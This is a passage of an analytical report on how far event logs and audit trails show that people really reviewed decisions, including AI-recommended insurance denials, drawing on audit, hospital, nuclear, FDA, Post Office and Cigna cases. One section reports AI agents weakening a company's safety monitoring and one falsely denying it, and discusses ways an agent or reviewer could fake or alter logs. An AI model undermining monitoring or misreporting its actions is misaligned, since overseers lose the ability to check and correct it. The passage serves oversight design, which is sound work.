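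*Does Process Mining Add to Internal Auditing?* (Jans, Depaire and Vanhoof, 2011) reports a similar result from purchasing at a large multinational financial institution, with the same three kinds of breach. This may well be the same bank, so the two papers may not be independent confirmations.

The bank's auditors had the same data as the researchers, so poor records don't explain what they missed. Part of the explanation is probably that process mining examines every transaction, which *The case for process mining in auditing* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2013) lists as one of the method's main benefits. Process mining also looks at the order of steps and who took them, while conventional analysis concentrates on amounts. But the researchers were testing a method they favoured, and they decided which transactions mattered. A payment without approval is a failure of control, but the bank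 may still have owed the money.

Process mining would also overlook a manager who signs every order without reading it. His orders would follow the most common sequence, so the software would treat them as normal and compare everyone else's orders against them.

### Missing steps and false alarms

Public auditors in Vienna used process mining in 2020 on purchases by Wiener Stadtwerke, one of Austria's largest infrastructure groups. In Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023), Handler and Preslmayr, two members of the city's staff, report that in about 7% of cases the invoice was recorded first and the order later. They took this as a sign that some employees were buying without authorisation.

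They also found that nobody had released 17% of the invoiced orders, but all of these were for office supplies, which did not need a release. Software that flagged every unreleased order would have raised a false alarm for about one invoiced order in six. This is easy to fix once somebody knows about the exemption, but the exemption was in the purchasing rules, not in the log.

Two people had to release any order above €20,000. The log contained two releases for every such order, but one release came from someone who had no authority to release an order of that size. The auditors could only discover this by comparing the log with a list of permissions.

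The log was not enough to show whether staff had carried out one important control. The rules required them to check every invoice before payment, but the system did not always contain a record of these checks. An invoice without a recorded check might have gone unchecked, or somebody might have checked it on paper. Werner's *Identifying the Absence of Effective Internal Controls* proposes automated procedures that search for missing controls, instead of testing each control by hand. Such a search could quickly list these invoices, but a person would still have to find out what happened to each. The insurer's auditor would have the same problem with the twelve denial letters that lack a recorded review.

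Searching for unusual sequences creates more work than testing a specific rule. At the European firm, about 900 of the 10,000 order lines did not match any of the eight common sequences. If an auditor spent ten minutes on each, she would need 150 hours. Testing the rule about releasing and receiving goods produced only 21 cases, all of them real breaches. It makes sense to start with specific rules, although they catch only problems that somebody has already thought of.

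The insurer could start with a rule that no letter may go out before the clinician decides. A second rule could flag denials that a clinician overturned and a supervisor later restored. If a supervisor had restored 40 such denials in May, the director's statement that clinicians reviewed every denial would be true but very misleading. The log would make those 40 denials easy to find.

### The assumption that nobody alters the log

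Jans and colleagues note that their argument does not cover an employee who can get into the computer system and change the event log. They add that any kind of auditing would be vulnerable to such a person.

Their assumption is reasonable for Mike and John, who have ordinary accounts. It is much less safe for a system administrator, or for a senior manager who can give the administrator orders. The claim that any audit would be equally vulnerable also goes too far. An auditor who phones AT&T and asks how much it billed does not depend on the log, and a hash of the log held outside the company would expose a later change.

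An administrator can keep events out of the log without altering any records by switching off part of the logging. Jans and colleagues acknowledge that companies often switch off some logging because comprehensive logging takes a lot of computing power. They also accept that someone could take over a colleague's keyboard once the colleague has logged in.

They suggest that the most important benefit of process mining may be deterrence, which is also why shops install fake security cameras. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and the laboratory experiments on continuous auditing give it little support.

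### When two nurses check a dose

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works from the original order without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "This is 5 millilitres of paracetamol, isn't it?"

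*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), by Westbrook and colleagues, reports what happened when observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The nurses gave 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of these, hospital policy required a double-check, and the observers noted how the nurses did it:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
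| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A log that listed two nurses for each of the 3,332 completed double-checks would have been accurate without showing that, in nearly 99% of them, the nurses did not check independently.

To find out whether the checks prevented errors, a reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observers' notes with the patients' medical records. Where policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses did one, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so there may have been no benefit.

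Double-checks seemed to help more when they were optional. Nurses chose to do one for 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these. Nurses may take a check more seriously if they have decided it is necessary. But those who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general, and the ranges of uncertainty for the two results overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. The study can't show how well independent checks work, because it included so few of them.

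The double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, so an auditor looking for suspiciously quick checks would probably have been satisfied. But two people can spend several minutes on a check without either forming a separate opinion.

The demand for a record may encourage primed checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observations and interviews in children's units, found that nurses had come to use primed checks as a practical way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign. The researchers called the process "performative at best". Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and some thought it pointless to verify a familiar dose that had been right for the last three shifts.

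Nurses may also disagree about what a signature confirms. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* examined policies and practice at 16 English hospital trusts. Under one trust's policy, the second signature was meant to confirm that the right patient was getting the right drug at the correct pump settings. Nurses in a focus group there thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe, so a nurse at that trust could honestly sign without looking at the pump.

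*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation with opioid medicines in which healthcare staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a proper double-check. The most common item was checking the dose, which 48% did. A single field marked "double-check completed" would not show which items each person performed.

### Surgical checklists on video

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has three parts: a sign-in before anaesthesia, a time-out before the first cut and a sign-out before the patient leaves. The team is supposed to read the items aloud and discuss them, and somebody then records that they did so.

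Video lets researchers compare the record with the conversation. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) did this for gynaecological operations using the OR Black Box, which records the operating room. According to a summary by Surgical Safety Technologies, which makes the device, the study covered 45 operations. Every team did the sign-in and the time-out, and 80% did the sign-out. But the quality of the checklists averaged 47% on video, compared with 89% in the electronic medical records.

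Surgical Safety Technologies also summarises a study of time-outs in an operating room equipped for imaging. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the items on average, but the video showed 46.8%. The median was 15 items in the reports and seven on video. Nearly every item except the patient's name was recorded less often on video than in the reports. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out or to complete it thoroughly.

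A company that sells recorders has an interest in showing that written records are unreliable. However, *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) comments on research with a Belgian surgical team, probably the same study, and describes a similar gap. The researchers thought the team might have come to use the checklist out of habit.

Other research supports the general finding, though with less direct comparisons. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. In Colorado, hospitals said that using checklists was standard practice. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, tested this with 854 observations from ten hospitals there and found compliance suboptimal. Several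 staff interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* said that colleagues marked incomplete checklists as complete.

This is strong evidence against trusting ticked boxes, but not evidence that automatic logs are wrong. The 89% and 95.5% figures are self-reports stored in an electronic system, like Dr Moreno's tick beside "I have read the full medical file".

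Staff don't always fill in every box. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* examined gynaecological operations by day and by night. It found the form in 93% of patients' charts, but staff had completed every item on only 22%. The paper also cites a study by van Klei and colleagues, in which the odds of death around the time of surgery were 56% lower when the team had completed the checklist, but no lower when it was incomplete. An incomplete checklist may therefore be a useful warning, although teams dealing with an emergency probably also have less time for checklists. If a hospital punished blank boxes, staff might fill them in without changing anything else they do, and the warning would be lost.

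### Inferring attention from clicks

The closest medical equivalent to the insurer's event log is the audit log of an electronic health record. American rules that took effect in 2005 require healthcare organisations to be able to record activity in systems that hold patients' data. In practice, nearly every such system logs who opened which patient's record, when, and what they did there. Researchers have used these logs to estimate how long clinicians spend reading notes, answering messages and seeing patients.

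Rule, Chiang and Hribar, in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*, reviewed 85 such studies. Only 19 had checked their measures against another source, and only nine of those had done it by watching clinicians. Five studies reported how accurate their time measurements were compared with direct observation. The results varied a great deal:

| Measure | Average from the log | Average from observation | Error |
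|---|---|---|---|
| Time using the record, per visit | 4.3 minutes | 3.0 minutes | +43% |
| Time using the record, per visit | 1.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes | −33% |
| Length of appointment | 13.8 minutes | 13.3 minutes | +4% |
| Length of appointment | 19.4 minutes | 22.5 minutes | −14% |
| Length of appointment | 24.4 minutes | 18.9 minutes | +29% |

If errors of this size applied to Dr Moreno's 94 seconds, she could have spent between about 66 and 141 seconds on case 20618. These are errors in averages, so the error for a single review could easily be larger.

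The timestamps are probably accurate, but the gaps between them are hard to interpret. Rule and colleagues print an example log in which a user opens one patient's summary at 13:05:32, with no other action logged until she opens it again at 13:13:32. She may have spent those eight minutes reading or getting a coffee.

Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, found that vendors handle gaps in activity differently. Epic stops counting time after five seconds without a click or keystroke. Cerner keeps counting as long as actions are less than 45 seconds apart, and also counts any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Researchers who wrote their own rules used limits ranging from 30 seconds to five minutes.

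Suppose Dr Moreno opens the file, clicks to a new page after 30, 60 and 90 seconds, and presses Confirm after 94. Cerner's rule would count all 94 seconds as active, while Epic's would count only about four, because the 30-second gaps exceed its limit. An auditor could therefore judge the same review acceptable or grossly inadequate depending on which company's software the insurer had bought. A short limit also penalises clinicians who read a long page without touching the mouse, even though the insurer wants them to read carefully. Seventeen of the articles in the 2022 review warned that their measures might undercount work for reasons like this, while six warned of overcounting.

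Only eight of the 102 articles in the newer review reported checking their measures. Most of those compared the log with clinicians' own reports, and one used screen recordings. Cerner had apparently compared its measures with direct observation of 337 clinicians in five health systems, but had not published the results. Rule, Kannampallil and colleagues, in *Guidance for reporting analyses of metadata on electronic health record use*, still describe substantial variation in how people record and analyse these data.

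### Why the two literatures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how a log entry relates to the event it records. When a bank employee clicks "release", that click is the approval, so a log of clicks can hardly be wrong about whether approval was given. When a nurse ticks a checklist, she is describing a conversation that took place away from the computer. When a researcher calculates reading time from a health record's log, she is guessing what somebody did between two clicks.

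The entry for case 20618 mixes all of these. The click on Confirm is the decision itself, "Criteria not met" is Dr Moreno's description of her reasons, and the 94 seconds of review are inferred from two timestamps.

The auditing researchers also asked a different question from the medical researchers, which was whether each step took place, in the right order and by the right person. The medical records do fairly well on that question too. Nurses completed some kind of double-check for 93.5% of the doses that required one. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review that included 13 studies of compliance, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, although how much of it they completed varied widely. The records misled readers who took them as evidence of how well staff had done the checks.

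The auditing studies did not examine how carefully people checked the purchases they approved. If observers had watched the bank's managers, they might have seen as many careless approvals as the medical researchers saw careless checks. The case for event logs therefore shouldn't include a claim that the approvals were sound.

An organisation can sometimes redesign a check so that part of its quality depends on the order of the steps, which logs record well. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse verify the dose from the original order before seeing the first nurse's work. Dr Moreno's review is currently a primed check, because the screen shows her "Deny: inpatient care not medically necessary" before she decides. The insurer could have her enter her own decision before it shows her the AI's recommendation. The log would then show whether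 she decided before seeing the recommendation, and how often she changed her decision afterwards.

Hiding the AI's recommendation would not be enough. The insurer sends clinicians only the cases that the AI recommends denying, so Dr Moreno knows the recommendation as soon as a case appears in her queue. To prevent this, the insurer would have to mix in cases that the AI recommends approving, and pay clinicians to review claims that it would otherwise have approved without them.

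## Cases of falsified, altered and wrongly trusted records

Hospital staff who ticked off half-finished checks may not have meant to deceive anyone. In other workplaces, people have invented entries, deleted unwelcome results and prosecuted the innocent on the evidence of a faulty computer. Some of these cases support using automatic records, because a machine's log showed that a signature was false. In others, the log was blank, misleading or wrong. Whether somebody compared two records controlled by different people often mattered more than whether the records were automatic.

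### Inspection rounds that nobody made

Operators at nuclear power plants walk regular rounds to inspect equipment and log the results. On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared one operator's log with the security department's records of card-operated doors. The operator had written "SAT" (satisfactory) for areas he was supposed to inspect, but according to the door records he had not entered some of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned the industry the following month in *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992). By then, companies had also found false entries at the Millstone and Oyster Creek plants, but none at Haddam Neck.

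Each "SAT" was a signed statement by an operator. The automatic door records were more reliable, partly because the security department kept them for its own purposes and the operators did not control them. But those records could only prove a log entry false. A card that opened the right door at the right time would show that the operator went in, not that he looked at the gauges. Door records would probably not have helped at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where two technicians failed to follow the procedure for testing reactor shutdown instruments and then made up the numbers on the data sheet.

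The insurer could run a similar comparison on the box Dr Moreno ticks to say she has read the full medical file. If the file server has no record of her account opening that file, the tick is probably false.

NRC inspectors then looked at plants across the country. The agency's follow-up letter, *Verification of Plant Records* (1993), reported at least one mismatch between logs and door records at about 30 sites. Some of the mismatches may have been honest. Several companies found operators who thought a signature meant only that somebody had done the round, so they could sign for a colleague in good faith. At one plant, operators could not reasonably have finished their rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to keep changing in and out of protective clothing. An insurer can create the same problem with a quota. A clinician who must decide 80 cases in an eight-hour day has six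 minutes for each, so if a proper review takes 20 minutes, she can't both meet the quota and keep an honest log.

The NRC sent formal notices to every company with false logs but fined none of them, explaining that the companies had found the problems themselves, or in the audits that followed its warning, and had dealt with them. Waiving fines in such cases is a sensible way to get organisations to compare their own records. It also treats them more favourably than American managers who disclose weak financial controls and then face lawsuits over what they knew.

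The practice continued with electronic logs. An NRC statement quoted by Paradies (2018) describes at least 13 operators who skipped rounds over three months and entered results into an electronic log anyway. These entries, like Dr Moreno's tick, were self-reports stored in software.

### Deleted tests and a blank audit trail

In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Ava Inc., a drug manufacturer in Illinois. The FDA's *Warning Letter Ava Inc* (2026) describes an automatic audit trail that showed no activity on one laboratory instrument from 23 to 30 September 2025. A simpler record, the laboratory's daily usage log, showed that staff had tested drugs on the instrument that week, so the audit trail was incomplete. An analyst told the inspectors that the system often crashed, which may fully explain the gap.

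Other records at Ava were incomplete because analysts ran samples informally before the official test, calling these runs "trial injections". In one case a trial result fell outside the permitted range. After another trial, the analyst ran the sample again, got an acceptable result and reported only that one.

A record can badly mislead in this way even if every number in it is genuine. Suppose a batch is so close to the limit that each test has a 50% chance of passing it. An analyst who tests it three times and reports the best result has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of a pass. The insurer's supervisors could do the same by sending a doubtful denial to one clinician after another until somebody upheld it. If the audit trail kept only the final review, it would show a qualified clinician agreeing with the AI.

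Ava told the FDA that the operator had broken company procedure by not recording the trial injection. But the written procedure for one type of instrument required a trial injection and excluded its result from the raw data. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed that procedure would have found nothing wrong, because the procedure itself was flawed.

Signatures at Ava were also unreliable. The company's rules required a quality assurance team, separate from the quality control staff, to approve finished products, but quality control had been approving them since at least 2023. Some analysts also shared one username and password for the instruments that test for impurities, so no one could tell from a log entry who had done the work.

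Ofni Systems, a software vendor, has republished parts of FDA letters to companies, including three about deleted records. One company had not switched on the audit trail for a folder named "Test", where analysts could delete files. Somebody had deleted some, and the company could not find out who or when. Another company's audit trail showed that somebody had permanently deleted a result. The analyst told the inspector that the laboratory ran more tests than it needed and deleted the bad ones. In a third case, inspectors noticed at least six deleted tests in the audit trails of two instruments, and when the company looked further, it found 25.

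Automatic trails were therefore much better evidence than the laboratories' official results, provided that someone had switched them on and read them. Ava had no written procedure for reviewing its audit trails. The company with 25 deletions had the evidence in its own files but did not look until an inspector prompted it.

### Keystrokes without work

An activity log can also be complete and unaltered while the activity is fake. In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees from its wealth- and investment-management unit. The bank's regulatory filings, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024), refer to "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". The filings' wording does not explain how the employees did this or how the bank found out. InvestmentNews reports that devices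 that imitate computer activity cost less than $20 on Amazon, and that it was unclear whether the employees had been working from home.

If the employees used such a gadget, any activity log would have recorded real signals from a real device, and the error would have been to treat those signals as work. Where health record software counts mouse movement as activity, a $20 gadget could make it appear that a reviewer spent 20 minutes reading a file they never opened. With slightly more effort, a reviewer could write a script, or ask an AI agent, to open each page and scroll through it at a human pace.

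A signed timesheet would probably have been no more accurate, since people who fake keystrokes can also lie on a form. Checking what the employees produced would have been better. A suspicious manager at the insurer could likewise ask Dr Moreno which facts in the file supported the denial, since the log doesn't record them.

### False entries with senior approval

The nuclear operators and laboratory staff hid things from their employers or from inspectors, but at the American telecoms company WorldCom, the falsification came from the top of the finance department. On 25 June 2002, the company admitted inflating its earnings by $3.8 billion, as Chambers (2022) recalls in *20 Years Later, WorldCom Is Still a Watershed Event for Internal Audit*.

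WorldCom paid other telephone companies to use their lines. It should have deducted this ordinary running cost from profit at once, but its accountants moved much of it into accounts for long-term investments, which made profits look higher. The company's internal auditors found the entries and could not get a proper justification for them. WorldCom's managers and its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had signed the accounts.

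A tamper-evident log would only have preserved these entries, but automated testing might have caught them sooner. The false entries averaged about $760 million a quarter for five quarters, and a rule that flagged large transfers from running costs to investments would easily have caught amounts of that size. But if the alert had gone only to the finance chief, who was behind the entries, he could have dismissed it or split the transfers into smaller ones to avoid triggering it.

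At an insurer, the equivalent would be a claims director who tells staff to record denials as "reviewed" after a batch approval. Her quarterly statement and the audit trail would agree because she controls both. An auditor would learn more from the clinicians or from a sample of the cases.

### Horizon

The UK Post Office trusted its accounting system, Horizon, over the people who used it. It began introducing Horizon in 1999 to its branches, most of which were run by local business people called subpostmasters. When Horizon showed shortfalls at many branches, the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters. It could prosecute them without going through the police or the public prosecutor.

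In the seven years before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* puts the number of subpostmasters the Post Office prosecuted afterwards at 736 over 15 years, or about 49 a year. The first figure counts convictions and the second counts prosecutions, but the increase is too large for that difference to matter much. Litigation that ended in the High Court in December 2019 established that computer errors had caused shortfalls blamed on subpostmasters. The government later moved to overturn hundreds of convictions.

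The automatic record was already wrong when the software produced it, so a hash chain would not have helped. In this case, a person's word was better evidence than the log. Somebody could have checked the disputed figures against records from outside Horizon, such as a bank's or a customer's, but the Post Office did not have to prove that the system had been working.

Discussions of audit trails for AI oversight tend to focus on reviewers who escape blame. Horizon is a reminder that a faulty trail can also lead to a careful reviewer being blamed. Suppose the insurer's software fails to store some of the events recorded when a clinician opens a file, as Jing's ledger did when several programs wrote to it at once. The trail would then make it look as if Dr Moreno had upheld denials without looking at the evidence. She would say that she had read every page, but a careless reviewer would say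 the same. Before disciplining her, the insurer should at least check whether the missing entries cluster at times of heavy load, and let her see the raw event log.

### Computer evidence in England and Wales

Until 1999, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal court in England and Wales had to prove that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on dropping this requirement. The Post Office supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly. Since 1999 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

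A defendant can in principle rebut the presumption, but *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, argues that the presumption makes it difficult for people to dispute the evidence. A subpostmaster who had no access to Horizon's code or error reports could not easily show what was wrong with it.

In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. Sarah Sackman, the minister responsible, warned in its press release against "a blanket 'no questions asked' acceptance" of digital evidence. The consultation closed in April 2025, and almost a year later peers were still asking the government for its conclusions.

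In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed to abolish the presumption through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. It would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or nobody reasonably could, and otherwise only if the court was reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew the amendment, trusting the minister, Baroness Levitt, to deal with the problem through court rules and guidance for prosecutors.

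Other countries already have stricter rules on digital evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House that, according to a letter he had received from the minister, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal tests of a system before anyone relies on its output, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that the criminal courts in those countries still functioned.

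On 1 May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The amendments are modest. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them as encouraging compliance with *existing* conditions for admitting evidence, which would not end the presumption. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record members' concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. That is a good objection to a blanket requirement, given how many prosecutions now involve a phone or a camera, but a weaker one to Chakrabarti's amendment, which exempted evidence that nobody challenged.

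The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee signed new rules at its next meeting, but its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) contain no discussion of computer evidence, so the presumption was still in place in June 2026. Lord Arbuthnot had also asked whether the government would change the rules for civil courts, since criminal rules would not cover a dispute between, say, a patient and an insurer.

Campaigners see the same pattern repeating with Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting system that ran from floppy disks. The government has agreed to compensate the people affected, and Lord Beamish thinks fewer than 30 of them have cases to review. But he said in a parliamentary debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, that the Post Office is opposing the first appeal. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the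 system that produced the evidence. New court rules will not help these people much unless they give them a way to do so.

### When the AI can reach its own log

In all of these cases, either people falsified the record or a program with no stake in the outcome got it wrong. An AI agent with enough access to an organisation's computers can also affect the record its overseers depend on. According to ABC News, OpenAI said in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two recent cases, and that one agent had falsely denied doing so.

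Whatever the cause, an agent's account of its own behaviour should count for no more than an operator's "SAT". If a manager signs a quarterly statement after only asking the agent whether everything was in order, her signature adds no independent evidence.

The agent therefore shouldn't write the log or have permission to change the software that does. Companies separate the job of ordering goods from that of confirming their arrival for a similar reason. The insurer's current AI only recommends denials, so it probably has no access to the review records. If the insurer replaces it with an agent that can also send letters, update case files and repair faulty software, the new agent may gain that access without anyone deciding to grant it. An agent that worked through Dr Moreno's account would be worse, because the trail would show her upholding denials that no clinician had seen. The laboratory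 with one shared password had a similar problem.

Someone outside the agent's reach also needs to hold a copy of the audit trail, because a trail stored with the records it protects can be lost with them. Clinical Pathways' *FDA Warning Letter to Sponsor* (2025) describes a clinical trial in which important data on patients' outcomes disappeared along with their audit trails. Outside copies of the log's hashes would reveal a later deletion, but an investigator would need a surviving copy of the full entries to learn what was deleted.

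Neither precaution helps if the recording stops before the event. Ava's blank week shows how easily a gap can go unnoticed when nobody expects a steady flow of entries. The recorder could write an entry every minute even when nothing happens, and a separate system could alert a person when the entries stop. That person should get the explanation from someone other than the agent, and treat the period as unmonitored until other evidence shows what happened.

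### How common these failures are

Case reports can't be used to measure how common false records are. People discover false records mostly when a second record contradicts them, so the best-hidden falsifications never become cases. There is also no case to report when an audit trail deters someone from cheating. The FDA sends warning letters to companies with significant violations, so a collection of these letters will make laboratories in general look worse than they are.

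Even the NRC's nationwide review doesn't settle the question. The review counted a site among the 30 or so if it had at least one mismatch, whether operators there had made one false entry or hundreds. The agency warned that the plants were hard to compare. Some had many more card-operated doors than others, so their records could expose more skipped rounds. Some companies checked far more entries after finding the first problem, which made them more likely to find another.

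For the same reason, we cannot tell from these cases whether automatic trails fail more or less often than signed statements. That would require a random sample of both, checked against independent evidence. If the insurer checked 300 random log entries against the file server's records and found three in which the reviewer had never opened the file, it would estimate that 1% of entries were false in this way, with a plausible range of about 0.2% to 3%. That estimate would not include reviewers who opened the file but ignored it.

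## What logs show about people reviewing AI outputs

Organisations seldom publish logs of their own reviews. Journalists made public one of the most revealing examples, a health insurer's logs that showed reviews too fast to be real. Such logs are most useful for detecting this kind of failure. They are much less useful for showing that a review was good, because approval rates, edits and written reasons can all look normal even when reviewers aren't paying attention. In a related case, outsiders who checked one AI company's safety statements agreed with the verdict but thought the evidence for it was weak.

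### 1.2 seconds a claim

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. The software compares each test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis isn't on Cigna's list for that test or treatment, the claim goes to a medical director, a company doctor who can refuse payment. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

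According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes a claim, the work would have taken 20,000 hours, which is about 60 doctors working full time for those two months. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors just clicked and submitted: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

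When a doctor signs 50 denials at once, no single claim has its own review time, so the 1.2 seconds must be an average. Even without timings, the counts show how little time was available for each claim. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. If she had spent 160 hours that month only on these claims, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

One of those claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland who wanted Cigna to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. He received a letter signed by the medical director saying that the test was not medically necessary. A careful review could have produced the same letter. The signature indicated that a doctor had taken responsibility for the decision, but only the internal spreadsheet showed how little time she could have spent on it.

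Cigna already had this evidence in the monthly scorecards it sent its medical directors, which showed how many PxDx cases each had cleared. Managers evidently used the numbers to measure output, and outsiders were the first to treat them as evidence about the quality of review. The doctors also had no reason to make themselves look slower than they were, unlike clinicians who know that auditors are looking for quick decisions.

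### Cigna's defence and the lawsuits

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". (Software that matches codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna is right that this is far from a modern AI system.) It said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, happens after treatment, and leads to denials of less than 1% of its claims. It also said most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim this way.

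In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides of a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offers no other. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. A person reading at normal speed reads about five words in 1.2 seconds, so either the figure is badly wrong or the doctors relied on the software to do the comparison for them.

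Relying on the software isn't always harmful. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the bill lists none of them, a doctor who spends ten minutes on the bill may well reach the same answer as the software. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. But he also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims. If he is right, the signature adds nothing to the software's output, and a patient or regulator who takes it for a second opinion is mistaken.

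Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. The test had found a deficiency, and he could hardly have documented an earlier one without a test. Seven months after the test, a reviewer independent of Cigna decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. We can't infer from his case how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Counting successful appeals wouldn't settle it either, since Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

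Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. At the end of March 2025 a federal judge dismissed their claim for the denied benefits but let other claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. Those claims allege that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and broke California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

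None of this has yet settled whether the reviews were adequate, but it has made Cigna disclose records that it would never have published otherwise. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth, another large insurer, has had to do the same in a suit over its nH Predict algorithm.

### When managers use the log to speed people up

Cigna also tracked how fast its doctors decided cases outside PxDx, where a nurse had recommended a denial or was unsure. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, tell the story of Debby Day, a medical director there for more than 15 years. She read patients' files closely and caught mistakes:

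- A nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would almost certainly have led to a denial.
- Another nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck, but the injury was to the patient's hip.
- Cigna had refused a test for a patient whose file mentioned a sexually transmitted disease. The patient actually had toenail fungus.

Cigna's monthly dashboard listed a "handle time" for each kind of case, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. It also gave each doctor a score. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the score, so the journalists worked out a formula:

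score = (cases decided × handle time for each) ÷ hours worked

This formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors exactly, and all but one of the rest to within one or two percentage points. In 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. Under the formula, a doctor who spent six minutes on every four-minute case, and did nothing else all month, would score 67% and miss the target.

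Day repeatedly asked her managers how they measured quality. On a recorded call, her supervisor said that nobody was asking her not to do quality work, but that she had to get her productivity up. She retired in 2022.

Cigna disputes much of this. It called Day a disgruntled former employee, said the journalists' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate (without saying how), and described the handle times as averages, not limits. It also said that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing and did not tie pay to handle times. Cigna's account is hard to reconcile with a 2019 email in which Day's boss told her that case volume was one of the factors in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

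An auditor who saw only the dashboard would have ranked Day among the weaker reviewers, because only a quarter of her colleagues had lower scores in February 2022. Catching mistakes did not raise her score, and the time she spent finding them lowered it.

### Five common indicators

An organisation that wants to learn about its reviewers from a log usually has some of these five measures to work with:

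| Indicator | What the log measures | Innocent reason for a worrying value | How to fake a good value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Interval between opening a case and deciding it | The case was simple | Leave the case open |
| Approval rate | Share of AI outputs that the reviewer accepts | The AI is usually right | Reject a few at random |
| Override rate | Share of results that the reviewer changes | The rules leave little room for judgement | Overturn cases that cost little |
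| Edits | Difference between the AI's draft and the final text | The draft was good | Reword the greeting |
| Written reasons | Text that the reviewer enters | Many cases have the same reason | Ask an AI to write them |

#### Time spent

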